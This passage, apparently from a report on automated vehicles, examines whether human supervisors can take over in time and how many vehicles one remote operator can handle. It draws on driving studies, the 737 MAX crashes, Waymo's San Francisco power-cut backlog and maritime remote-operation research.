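Large aeroplanes already carry crash-protected recorders for flight data and cockpit sound. For software that learns, EASA's guidance distinguishes three uses of recorded data. Airlines need the data to check whether crews are using the system safely, and manufacturers need it to detect changes in how the system performs. Investigators need it to reconstruct the sequence of events after an accident, which is the only use that requires a crash-protected recorder.

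Recording should start automatically, no later than the system does, and continue for as long as the system operates. Investigators reconstructing an accident should be able to establish the system's inputs and outputs, in order, and when its cooperation with the pilot broke down. This may require recording voices or even images of what the pilot did at the controls. A flight data recorder alone might show that the pilot rejected the software's advice, but not that a warning had distracted them.

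Under EASA's approach, airlines and manufacturers should be able to collect data over long periods and look for trends. This is better suited to finding near misses than the rule for ships, which should keep their data for 30 days. EASA sets no single retention period for this purpose, so how far back the data goes will depend on the arrangements for each system.

Official accident investigations aim to prevent further accidents, and EASA's guidance expressly separates this aim from establishing individual responsibility. A recording used in an investigation may still show that an alert gave the crew too little time to respond, or that the software never displayed its low confidence.

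## Whether a supervising person can notice, understand and act in time

A cockpit recording can show after an accident that the crew had too little time. Whether people usually have enough time is the main factual dispute between those who rely on a person to step in and those who want the machine to keep the vehicle safe. Many experiments have measured how quickly people respond, but fewer have examined whether the response gets the vehicle out of danger.

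### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mostly about industrial plant operators. Designers automate work because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they do not know how to automate. The operator then has to watch for failures and take over when one occurs, and both jobs are harder than the routine work the machine now does.

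Bainbridge cited Norman Mackworth's finding that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The operator is also supposed to check the computer's decisions, even though designers automated them because a computer makes them faster or better than a person can.

Taking over from automation is hard because people lose skills they do not use and need time to build an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone responding to an alarm has not had this preparation.

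Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested how well 16 airline pilots had kept their manual flying skills, using a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots were rusty but could still handle the controls and scan the instruments. This small group had more trouble with mental tasks that are usually automated, such as keeping track of their position without a map display.

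The last irony Bainbridge describes is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. She did not conclude that people should leave the control room, so both sides of the dispute can cite her. Her paper explains why a takeover might fail but does not measure how often takeovers fail.

### What has to happen in the time available

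The table compares three intervals. UN Regulation 157 normally gives a driver at least ten seconds, Johnsen and Park say a crisis can require ten minutes, and Boeing assumed that 737 MAX pilots would respond in roughly four seconds.

| Vehicle and speed | Interval | Distance covered | What the person has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) | 10 seconds | 300 metres | Look up, put down a phone, find the hazard, check the mirrors, choose between braking and steering, and act |
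| Ship at 12 knots | 10 minutes | 3.7 kilometres | Reach the console, work out which vessels are on a collision course and who must give way, choose a manoeuvre and start it |
| Airliner at 250 knots | 4 seconds | About 500 metres | Notice an unexpected movement, recognise it among any other warnings and counter it |

The vehicle's response also takes up part of the available time. A car travelling at 30 metres per second that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 75 metres to stop. If an obstacle is 300 metres ahead, the driver has to start braking within 225 metres, or 7.5 seconds. A loaded ship may need several minutes to turn or slow down, so an officer who has ten minutes and spends all of them understanding the situation may have no time left to manoeuvre.

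### How quickly drivers respond

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The slowest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so it mostly shows how long people take when they are in no hurry.

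By comparing conditions within the same study, Zhang and colleagues could also estimate what makes drivers faster or slower.

| Condition | Effect on the average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | 1.35 seconds longer |
| Holding a device | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Eyes closed beforehand (few studies) | 1.19 seconds longer |
| Looking at something else, hands free | 0.29 seconds longer |
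| A request to take over, compared with none | 0.58 seconds shorter |
| A second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 second shorter |
| A warning by sound or vibration, compared with a visual one (few studies) | 1.41 seconds shorter |

Although an average of 2.72 seconds is well within a limit of ten seconds, the average driver is not the one most likely to crash. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a presentation of the same results, warn that individual drivers may have taken much longer and that collisions are outliers in the distribution.

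The spread of response times can be used to estimate how long slow drivers take. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, lists an experiment in which younger drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds on average to respond, with a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds. If the times follow a log-normal distribution, which has the long tail of slow responses usually found in such experiments, about one driver in a hundred would need more than 9.6 seconds. At 30 metres per second, the car would by then have covered 288 of its 300 metres.

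That estimate may be too pessimistic, because the takeover in the experiment was not urgent and some drivers may have taken their time. Zhang and colleagues call for research that separates drivers' ability to take over from their motivation. On the other hand, only five of their 129 studies used a real car, and people in a simulator usually know that something is about to happen.

### From the first movement to a safe vehicle

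Researchers commonly time a driver's response up to the moment the driver turns the wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal by more than 10 per cent, but a driver can do either without understanding what is ahead.

Reaction time alone is a bad measure of a successful takeover, because a quick response can also be a poor one. The *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found that faster takeovers were associated with harsher braking and steering, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. An urgent situation can produce both a fast reaction and a crash, so this does not prove that drivers would be safer if they responded more slowly.

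Experiments often give distracted drivers seven seconds to take over, but Liang and colleagues cite evidence that drivers still have a poor grasp of the situation after that time. In the examples they list, researchers recommended between 5 and 15 seconds. On average, the recommended time left drivers 6 seconds after their first deliberate input, which took 2.65 seconds. Researchers usually stop timing at that first input, so their measurements leave out most of the time a driver needs.

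Giving drivers more time helps only up to a point, because they may take a very early request to take over for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues propose that the car should predict how long its driver will need and add a margin, which would suit drivers who take longer to respond better than a fixed limit. But the car would have to make that prediction before the takeover, and an error would matter most for the drivers who need the most time.

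A driver who is aware of the surroundings does not reliably take over well. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) cites an experiment in which drivers' situational awareness before the takeover made no significant difference to collision risk or to the quality of the car's path, whereas mental stress made both worse. Information and fitness are therefore separate conditions, because a well-informed driver may still have no mental capacity to spare.

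*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) draws on 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers supervising Level 2 systems on real roads. Wang and Zhou analysed 6,206 in which the driver was not simply turning, changing lanes or stopping at a junction. In 2,031 of these, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged.

Wang and Zhou measured danger by time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5 per cent of the 2,031 cases, the lowest time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. They estimate that about three-quarters of the conflicts had eased within five seconds, meaning the car had stopped closing on the vehicle ahead or the time to collision had recovered.

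A driver can be braking hard enough to avoid a collision even while the time to collision is falling. Suppose a car is 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second, which gives a time to collision of 3 seconds. If the driver brakes 2 metres per second squared harder than the car in front, the gap shrinks by 25 metres and then stops shrinking, leaving 5 metres to spare. The time to collision still falls at first, because it rises only when the difference in braking exceeds the square of the closing speed divided by the gap, which is initially 10² ÷ 30 = 3.3 metres per second squared.

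The road data therefore show that danger often continues after the driver takes over, but not that drivers handle it badly. The data may also omit cases in which the driver never noticed a danger and so did not take over, which would make human supervision look more effective than it is.

### Takeovers at sea

Fewer researchers have studied takeovers on ships. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) summarises three studies, including the following two. In a controlled study of remote supervision by Veitch and colleagues (2024), having 20 seconds to respond instead of 60 materially affected the outcome, and a lack of decision support made the outcome worse. First results for highly automated inland vessels, reported by Shyshova and colleagues (2024), suggest that takeovers take more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios.

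Wróbel and colleagues (2025) surveyed people about conventional merchant ships. The answers suggest that an officer may need minutes to reach the controls and regain situational awareness, and that the time available in a hazardous situation is several minutes, with wide variation. Although mariners have more time to respond than drivers, they also need more. A survey is weaker evidence than a timed trial, but the answers cast doubt on the common assumption that a ship's officers always have plenty of time.

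Even the shorter delays matter in a harbour. A ship at 12 knots covers about 120 metres in 20 seconds and 370 metres in 60, which may be far enough to hit a quay.

### Displays that help and displays that overload

A good display can shorten the time a person needs to understand the situation. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covers 100 studies on autonomous ships and found that unsafe human actions cluster around handovers and emergencies. It recommends displays that show collision risks on the chart and trace the software's decisions to the collision regulations. An operator who sees that the ship is about to turn right to avoid a trawler, and under which rule, can check that decision without working out the movements of every ship nearby.

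The review proposes displays that avoid overloading operators in an emergency by adapting to estimates of each operator's mental state. They would explain less when the operator is under strain. This is still a proposal, and such a display could hide something important if the estimate is wrong.

Head-up displays, which project information into the driver's view of the road, have a small measured benefit for drivers. In the review of 51 studies, they were associated with takeovers that were 14.8 per cent shorter. For a takeover of 2.72 seconds, that saves 0.4 seconds, or 12 metres at 30 metres per second. This can be enough to prevent a collision, but it cannot make up for a driver's misunderstanding of what the car is doing.

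### An experiment on shared and traded control

If people respond badly after a long time with nothing to do, one remedy is to keep them involved. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of dividing the steering of a partly automated car between the driver and the software. In shared control, both steer together, and the driver feels the software's steering as a force on the wheel. In traded control, only one steers at a time. A driver who applies more than a slight force takes over completely, and the software gradually resumes steering after the driver has relaxed for more than a second.

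The experiment used a driving simulator with a virtual reality headset and a steering wheel that could push back. The 24 participants were aged 23 to 36 and came from the student and research community at Delft University of Technology. Their car travelled at a fixed 50 kilometres an hour on a two-lane rural road, and they could steer but not brake or accelerate. To overtake slower traffic, they had to move into the opposite lane between oncoming vehicles.

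Each participant drove once manually and then four times with each kind of control, in random order. On every automated run, the software failed without warning and steered towards a motorcyclist as if it had not detected the rider. The car would hit the motorcyclist unless the driver intervened. George and colleagues had told participants beforehand that the system might make mistakes that could cause collisions.

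After each automated run, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10. These covered whether they had enough control, understood the car, felt understood by it, worked together with it, felt responsible, felt safe and trusted it. The simulator recorded reaction times, steering forces, the smoothness of the path, the time to collision and the number of takeovers. At the end, participants described in their own words what had strengthened or weakened their sense of control.

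Drivers did better with shared control. They reacted sooner, by 1.33 standard deviations, and their strongest push on the wheel was gentler. Their shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist was also longer, by 0.35 standard deviations. They intervened more often. The two kinds of control did not differ clearly in the smoothness of the path or in how much the driver and the software pushed against each other.

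Participants also tended to rate shared control higher for control, cooperation, safety and trust, although George and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory. Ratings for responsibility were high in both cases. Participants commented that they disliked abrupt takeovers and forces that opposed what they were trying to do.

Drivers' ratings of how they felt were a poor guide to how they performed. George and colleagues predicted 15 links between the ratings and the recorded behaviour, and the data supported only one, which was that drivers felt less understood the more they and the software pushed against each other. Contrary to another prediction, drivers who reacted later felt more in control. The software followed a fixed path and did not adapt to anyone, so the sense of being understood came from how the wheel felt.

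The experiment gives modest support to keeping drivers' hands involved, but several features limit it:

- The failure occurred on every automated run, so participants had reason to expect it. This says little about someone who meets a first failure after months of uneventful driving.
- The participants were few, young and mostly academic, and a simulated crash hurts nobody.
- Traded control came without sounds or requests to take over, which might have narrowed the difference.
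- The researchers detected a driver's response from different signals in the two conditions. In shared control, they counted a takeover whenever the driver began to push against the software, so the higher count may partly reflect the definition.

George and colleagues present the results as preliminary evidence for their method, not as general findings about drivers. Shared control also requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, so it cannot help a Level 3 user who is free to read.

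### What the 737 MAX crews did not know

The crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019 killed 346 people. In both, a sensor wrongly indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high. Software called MCAS, which relied on one such sensor at a time, repeatedly moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew had not been trained to recognise it. The company reasoned that pilots did not need to know why the tail was moving without their command, because they already had a checklist that told them to switch off its electric motors. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that a crew would recognise the movement and respond within about four seconds.

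The United States National Transportation Safety Board examined that assumption in a 2019 safety recommendation report. Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by triggering MCAS without simulating the sensor fault that activated it on the real flights. That fault also shook the control column and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude. The real crews therefore had to find the problem among several misleading signs, which was much harder than the task Boeing had tested.

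Boeing also had evidence that four seconds could be too short. According to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee, one of the company's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and called the result catastrophic. MCAS could move the tail by 0.27 degrees per second, up to 2.5 degrees at a time, so the tail would have moved by 1.1 degrees after four seconds and by the full 2.5 after ten.

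The crews could have switched off the stabilizer motors. Other pilots did so when they met the same fault in the same aircraft on the flight before the Lion Air crash, and they reached their destination. That flight is the best argument for blaming the later crews, but its pilots had help from a third pilot in the cockpit. One success with that help does not show that most crews would have found the solution in time.

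The Ethiopian crew knew more, because Boeing and the FAA had issued instructions after the first crash. They correctly switched off the tail's motors, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail back by hand. After they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again. American investigators later argued that the crew's failure to control the speed had also contributed to the crash. Even so, switching off the motors worked only if the crew did it early enough.

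Before the 737 MAX returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to activate only once for each event. Regulators also required simulator training. These changes gave pilots better information and practice, but they also made recovering the aircraft easier and less likely to be necessary.

### What monitoring, training and earlier warnings improve

Driver monitoring can keep people's eyes on the road, but they may still fail to act. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes a test-track study of 76 people who supervised a very reliable driver assistance system. After about half an hour, an object appeared in the lane. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had been told explicitly about the system's limits. Yet 21 drivers (28 per cent) hit the object while looking at it,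 apparently because they expected the car to deal with it.

This result is hard to reconcile with a rule that treats a watching driver as a sufficient safeguard. It also fits Bainbridge's argument, since people had learned not to intervene after the car performed well for half an hour.

Practice improves reaction times. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled, drivers were one second faster at their second takeover than at their first. But the second takeover usually came soon after the first, in the same experiment, so the gain may not last until a real emergency months later. Airline pilots return to the simulator regularly for this reason, while most drivers never practise a takeover.

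Alerts have some of the largest measured effects. In the review of 51 studies, takeovers with alerts were 64.7 per cent shorter, although Zhang and colleagues found a smaller reduction of 0.58 seconds. The two reviews combined different experiments and calculated the effect differently, so neither figure applies to every car. Alerts cannot help when the system fails to detect its own mistake, as happened on every automated run in the Delft experiment.

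A vehicle can also help by behaving cautiously until the person is ready to take over. Christensen and colleagues built a system for small vessels that uses an AI model to interpret images and choose a cautious manoeuvre from a pre-checked set, or hold the vessel in place, until an operator takes over. It can respond to things whose meaning matters more than their position, such as a flag marking a diver in the water. The system chose better manoeuvres than simple geometric rules did on 40 harbour scenes, and it worked in a trial on the water. The test was small, but the approach directly addresses the shortage of time and lets the operator override the vessel at any moment.

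### What result would settle the dispute

A decisive test would expose ordinary people who had supervised a system for weeks or months to one rare, unexpected failure each. Researchers would record both when the person first moved and whether the vehicle avoided harm. For comparison, they would then put the same vehicle in the same situation with nobody responding. The test would need to include failures with and without warnings, because a person may respond well to a warning but miss a failure that comes without one.

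Such a test would need far more people than most experiments have. If all 24 participants in a study succeeded, the true failure rate could still be as high as 12 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To show that fewer than one person in a hundred fails, researchers would need about 300 participants with no failures. Each participant could take part only once, because the event would not surprise them a second time.

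Relying on a person to step in would be justified if people prevented clearly more harm than the vehicle did alone, even after long quiet periods. If the vehicle did as well alone, requiring a person to take over would add little except a risk of making things worse.

Researchers cannot stage dangerous failures on public roads, but the data that Level 3 cars must already store could help them learn whether drivers take over in time. The records would have to include every request to take over, especially those that nobody answered, and what happened to the car afterwards. They would still omit failures that the car never detected, so investigators would have to identify those from crashes and near misses.

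## How many vehicles one remote operator can control

Most takeover experiments give one person one vehicle, but companies save the most from remote operation when one person serves several. Each added vehicle leaves the operator less time for the others. Whether the operator still has control depends on how many vehicles there are and what the operator does for them.

### The work behind the ratio

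A remote driver can control only one vehicle at a time, because steering and braking take continuous attention. During a shift, a driver may bring ten stranded cars home one after another. A remote supervisor can watch several vehicles, until the supervisor begins to miss things or two vehicles need attention at once. A remote assistant, who responds only when a vehicle sends a request, can serve many more. The limit depends on how often requests arrive, how long each response takes and how long a vehicle can safely wait.

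Nick, Kluy and Deml (2026), in *Teleoperation in Rail and Tram Systems*, reviewed 20 publications on the remote operation of trains and trams and noted that most remote-operation workplaces combine several of these tasks. Nine of the publications focused on remote driving and eight on supervision. None focused on remote assistance, which should allow the most vehicles per operator.

A ratio of vehicles to operators that works for assistance can fail when the operator has to drive. Tesla's remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey on his questions to seven companies in 2026. They cannot help another car while they are driving.

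### A queue for one operator

Suppose one remote assistant serves 20 vehicles, each of which needs 3 minutes of help every 5 hours. Together they need 60 minutes of help in every 300, so the assistant is busy 20 per cent of the time. Assume that calls arrive at random and that help times follow an exponential distribution, with many short calls and a few long ones. Queueing theory then gives the average wait:

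average wait = average help time × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share) = 3 × 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75 minutes

Calls wait 45 seconds on average, but four in five get an answer at once and the rest wait nearly 4 minutes on average. About 12 per cent of all calls wait more than 2 minutes.

Waiting times grow faster than the fleet. With 50 vehicles, the assistant is busy half the time and the average wait is 3 minutes. With 80 vehicles, the average wait is about 12 minutes, or slightly less in practice because a vehicle that is already waiting does not call again. Even an assistant who is idle half the time may therefore take too long to help a car that has stopped in a traffic lane.

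Companies can shorten the wait by letting assistants share vehicles, which is a good reason to run large operations centres. If ten assistants share 200 vehicles, the ratio is still one to 20, but only about one call in 20,000 has to wait, because all ten assistants are almost never busy at once.

These figures all assume that the vehicles call independently. If one event makes all 20 vehicles call at once, the last one waits an average of 57 minutes while the other 19 are helped. Sharing ten assistants among 200 vehicles does not help, because the last vehicle still waits about 57 minutes. A centre that almost never keeps a vehicle waiting on a normal day can therefore be overwhelmed for an hour when one event affects the whole city.

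### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. Three days later, Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that a spike in these requests had created a backlog.

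The timeline below combines Waymo's (2026) account, filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the service, and the city's reply, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026).

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | Some traffic signals have already gone dark | Waymo |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic | City |
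| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation far exceed the usual number | Waymo |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out; a stalled Waymo car on its route delays its arrival by 40 minutes | City |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service | Waymo |
| 18:00 to 20:00 | The city receives the most reports of incidents involving driverless vehicles | City |

Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Only 829 Waymo cars entered the area, and some stopped more than once. SFCTA (2026), from the county's transport authority, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) are therefore wrong to describe more than 1,500 stalled taxis. Not every stop involved a dark signal, since ordinary congestion could also cause a stop. In more than 96 per cent of stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest.

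The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Its emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city concedes that it cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut in its records, and that busy staff probably left many incidents out.

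Waymo's explanation is plausible. The company says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so they could evidently handle most of them. The problems arose when many cars sent requests for help at about the same time. But Waymo's statement that its cars had no notable problems in the first hours is hard to reconcile with the car at the substation.

CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports another cause, that mobile coverage failed and the cars lost contact with their base. Patchy coverage may have made the problem worse, but it cannot by itself explain a surge in requests, because a car without a connection cannot send one. Outsiders can do little to check how much each cause contributed. Waymo initially claimed that even the number of stops was confidential, and the city says it still has no access to data on where the stops happened or how long they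 lasted.

Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the disruption looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The distinction is not entirely clear, because the cars were following a rule that Waymo had chosen. When its fleet was small, Waymo set its cars to request confirmation as a precaution. It kept the practice as the fleet grew, which created a risk for the city once hundreds of cars were doing it.

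The order in which staff answer requests also matters. A car blocking an ambulance needs help sooner than one on a quiet street, but the dispatchers who knew which car was blocking the ambulance were waiting in a separate queue. Photographs showed some robotaxis blocking others, and Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, pointed out that staff might have to free particular cars first. An assistant who handles each request separately may tell a car to proceed when another stalled car is in its way.

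Waymo's main remedy is to mark areas that have a power cut, so that cars there now ask for confirmation less often. An alert also warns managers when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase. According to SFCTA, the company can now put urgent problems first. At a hearing in March 2026, its representatives said they could bring in more assistants when demand rose, but KQED reports that they could not say how many extra staff they had hired for surges.

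These changes should help in another power cut, but an earthquake or flood could cause every car to send a different request at once. Since July 2026, California has required companies to let emergency services reach a human operator by phone within 30 seconds, but this rule doesn't cover requests from the cars themselves. Waymo cars were involved in gridlock again on 4 July 2026, and the mayor then asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). It is not clear whether a shortage of remote staff contributed that time.

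### Current staffing

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per assistant, although some will be parked or charging. The assistants do not watch the cars continuously, and a car can reject their advice.

All seven companies refused to tell Senator Markey's office how often their staff help, but Waymo's figures set an upper limit on the average time its staff spend helping per ride. Waymo has 70 people on duty at all times, who together work about 706,000 minutes a week, and its cars provide over 400,000 rides a week. Staff therefore spend less than 1.8 minutes per ride on average, and probably much less, since they also spend time waiting for calls. The average does not show whether most rides need a few seconds of help or a few rides need a great deal.

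The figure of 70 also includes people with different powers. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), only the US-based Event Response Team, which handles crashes and other safety incidents, could move a stopped vehicle. In an emergency, the size of that team may matter more than the overall ratio.

Public staffing figures for drone delivery are harder to find, and Waymo's ratio would be a poor guide to them because a stationary taxi can wait for an answer, while a hovering drone drains its battery. If 20 drones with 30 minutes of battery left called one operator at once, and each needed 3 minutes of help, about half would run out of power before their turn. A company can justify a high ratio of drones to operators only if each drone can return or land safely without an answer.

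On Dutch inland waterways, remote control has not yet reduced crew sizes. Shipping companies are investing in control centres, hoping to sail with fewer people aboard or for longer hours with the same crew. But according to the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's letter to parliament of 16 December, *Aanbieding rapport verkenning veiligheidsaspecten op afstand bestuurd varen* (2025), exemptions for remote control still required a full, qualified crew aboard, so for the time being the remote operator was an addition to the crew.

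### One operator and several ships

Most remote operations centres for ships still assign one operator to each vessel, according to Christensen and colleagues. They also cite a study by Veitch and colleagues in which people performed worse when supervising three vessels than when supervising one, and worse when they had less time to respond.

The comparison suggests that designers should choose the number of vessels and the time allowed for a takeover together. A supervisor might manage three vessels in open water with several minutes' warning, but not three approaching a harbour. The comparison does not show whether two vessels would have been too many, or whether better displays could make three manageable. Christensen and colleagues knew of no published demonstration that one operator can reliably supervise several vessels in realistic conditions.

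One remedy is to divide the work between several people. *Identification of Competences for MASS Operators in Remote Operation Centres* (2023) summarises a study for the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA). The researchers analysed work aboard a small container ship, a passenger and vehicle ferry and a bulk carrier, and used the results to model remote operations centres for ships with and without a crew.

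Under the proposed division of roles, navigators plan and monitor a fleet's voyages, engineers monitor the machinery, and system administrators look after the automation. Senior navigators either supervise the fleet or control individual ships, and take direct control in an emergency. A navigator can therefore keep watching the other ships while a senior navigator steers the one in trouble.

This arrangement keeps to the limit of one vehicle per remote driver, but EMSA's summary gives no ratio for any of the roles. The number of senior navigators determines how many emergencies the centre can handle at once. If each ship needs direct control 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, then in a fleet of ten, two or more ships will need it at once about 0.4 per cent of the time. With 30 ships, the figure is 3.6 per cent, more than eight times as high. These overlaps would be more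 common still if a storm affected all the ships.

Even a well-staffed centre may need to change its arrangements as the fleet grows. Under the maritime code, adding a second ship may be a reason to review an approval, and alerts should be grouped by ship. Grouping alerts helps the operator find a problem but does not give them time to solve two at once.

### Delay, lost pictures and lost links

Delay affects both the picture the remote operator sees and the command the operator sends back, as it did with the driverless shuttle. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. A round trip to a centre abroad therefore takes about half a second, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 7 metres.

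Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no equivalent limit for remote assistance. A half-second delay matters little when an operator is telling a stopped car whether a road is closed, especially if the car has already waited three minutes for someone to answer. The delay matters more if the scene is changing quickly.

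The longest delays can also be much longer than the average. May Mobility, another operator of automated vehicles, reported typical delays of 100 to 140 milliseconds but a worst case of 500. Tesla and Aurora gave Markey's office no figures. The omission is more serious for Tesla because its staff can drive the car remotely, although at 10 miles an hour the car travels only about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds.

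The picture can also fail while the rest of the link still works. An operator can tell that something is wrong when the screen goes black, but a frozen picture of an empty road may look normal, so the display needs to show how old the picture is. Operators who switch between many vehicles especially need this, because they have not been watching long enough to notice that nothing is moving.

The companies told Markey's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous or outdated advice. The National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car had relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant when it passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, which casts doubt on the companies' claim. Markey's office asks whether delay contributed, but that remains unknown. If the assistant made a mistake, a faster link would not have helped, and a long queue might lead to more mistakes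 by making assistants hurry.

When the whole link fails, each vehicle has to do something without waiting for advice.

| Vehicle | Usual response to a lost link | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi | Pulls over and stops | There may be nowhere to stop without blocking the street |
| Remotely controlled inland ship with a crew | The boatmaster aboard takes over | The boatmaster may be away from the wheelhouse or not know the current plan |
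| Seagoing ship with nobody aboard | Enters its approved fallback state, for example by slowing down and anchoring | Current, depth or traffic may make this unsafe |
| Delivery drone | Follows a programmed route home or to a landing place | It may lack the battery to get there |

A fallback that is safe for one vehicle may not be safe for a fleet. One taxi stopped at the kerb is a nuisance, but if a network failure makes hundreds pull over together, they can block streets that ambulances need. Similarly, a failure at a remote operations centre would leave every ship it serves without an operator at once.

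Lost links are a prominent concern in shipping. *Developing Human-Autonomy Teaming Strategies for Maritime Cyber Security Resilience* (Palbar Misas, Tam and Jones) cites a European project on autonomous ships that attributed 43 per cent of the causal factors in its loss scenarios to cyber-attacks or connectivity problems. The figure is based on what analysts thought could go wrong and doesn't measure how often it does, but it is a good reason to test these failures before increasing the number of ships per operator.

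### Handing control back to the ship

The Dutch letter presents a study of remotely controlled inland shipping by MARIN, a maritime research institute. Earlier Dutch studies came from companies and dealt with individual ships, while MARIN examined the risks of the whole concept, including sailing with a smaller crew and with software that keeps the ship on a planned track.

MARIN assumed that a ship with any crew always needs a responsible boatmaster aboard who can take control quickly. It concluded that remotely controlled ships could sail safely with fewer people, provided that losing the link does not suddenly leave the ship without steering. Until ships can keep themselves safe when the link is lost, a sufficiently qualified person has to be in the wheelhouse. MARIN recommends that authorities decide what training this person needs.

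This condition limits what companies can save, because one remote operator cannot replace the people in several wheelhouses. Companies may still be able to reduce the rest of the crew. A person who is in the wheelhouse only in case the link fails has a dull job and is as likely as any other supervisor to stop paying attention.

MARIN wants unambiguous procedures for handing control back, including in emergencies. For example, an operator ashore may change the plan and decide to pass an oncoming barge on the left. If the link fails before the operator tells the boatmaster, the boatmaster may steer right, as the old plan required. MARIN lists poor briefing about changes to the voyage as a separate risk. The boatmaster may also have little time to work out what is happening.

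The control centre should be "functionally equivalent" to the wheelhouse, meaning operators can perform every navigation task there. The ministry plans to set technical requirements for centres on this basis and to consider the study's findings when it assesses exemptions. It is also examining whether to allow smaller crews under an exemption. MARIN identified risks but did not measure how often they cause accidents, so the study supports these precautions but cannot be used to determine how many ships one operator can safely control.

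### What would justify a ratio

A company that proposes one operator for 20 vehicles should be able to show how often the vehicles request help, how long the help takes and how both vary over the day. It needs figures for the worst hour as well as averages, because that hour determines whether anyone waits dangerously long. It should also show how long each vehicle can safely wait where it operates. For supervisors, who have to notice problems without a request, it would need experiments at the proposed ratio that include long quiet periods and times when two vehicles need help at once.

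Regulators would then need evidence about events that affect the whole fleet. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman argues that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road safety regulator, wants federal rules that guarantee backup remote operations after a catastrophic failure. San Francisco has asked California to require emergency plans that expand as a company's fleet grows, and exercises with public agencies to test them. Exercises are especially useful because they can reveal an overloaded hotline before a real emergency.

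For example, if all 20 vehicles in the queue call at once and none can safely wait more than 10 minutes for an answer, the company needs about five assistants instead of one. One assistant would be enough if each answer took 30 seconds instead of 3 minutes, because the last vehicle would then wait 9.5 minutes. Better software might prevent most of the calls, but the company would have to show that the vehicles can safely do without the answers.

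## Who answers when a person had the duty but not the means

Suppose 20 driverless cars call one remote assistant at once. The last car in the queue blocks an ambulance for most of an hour, and the patient dies. The assistant worked as fast as anyone could, the engineers did not foresee the jam, and the manager who set the staffing level followed company policy. The family may conclude that no one is responsible. Or the company may point out that answering calls was the assistant's job and dismiss the assistant over one that nobody could have answered in time.

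### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

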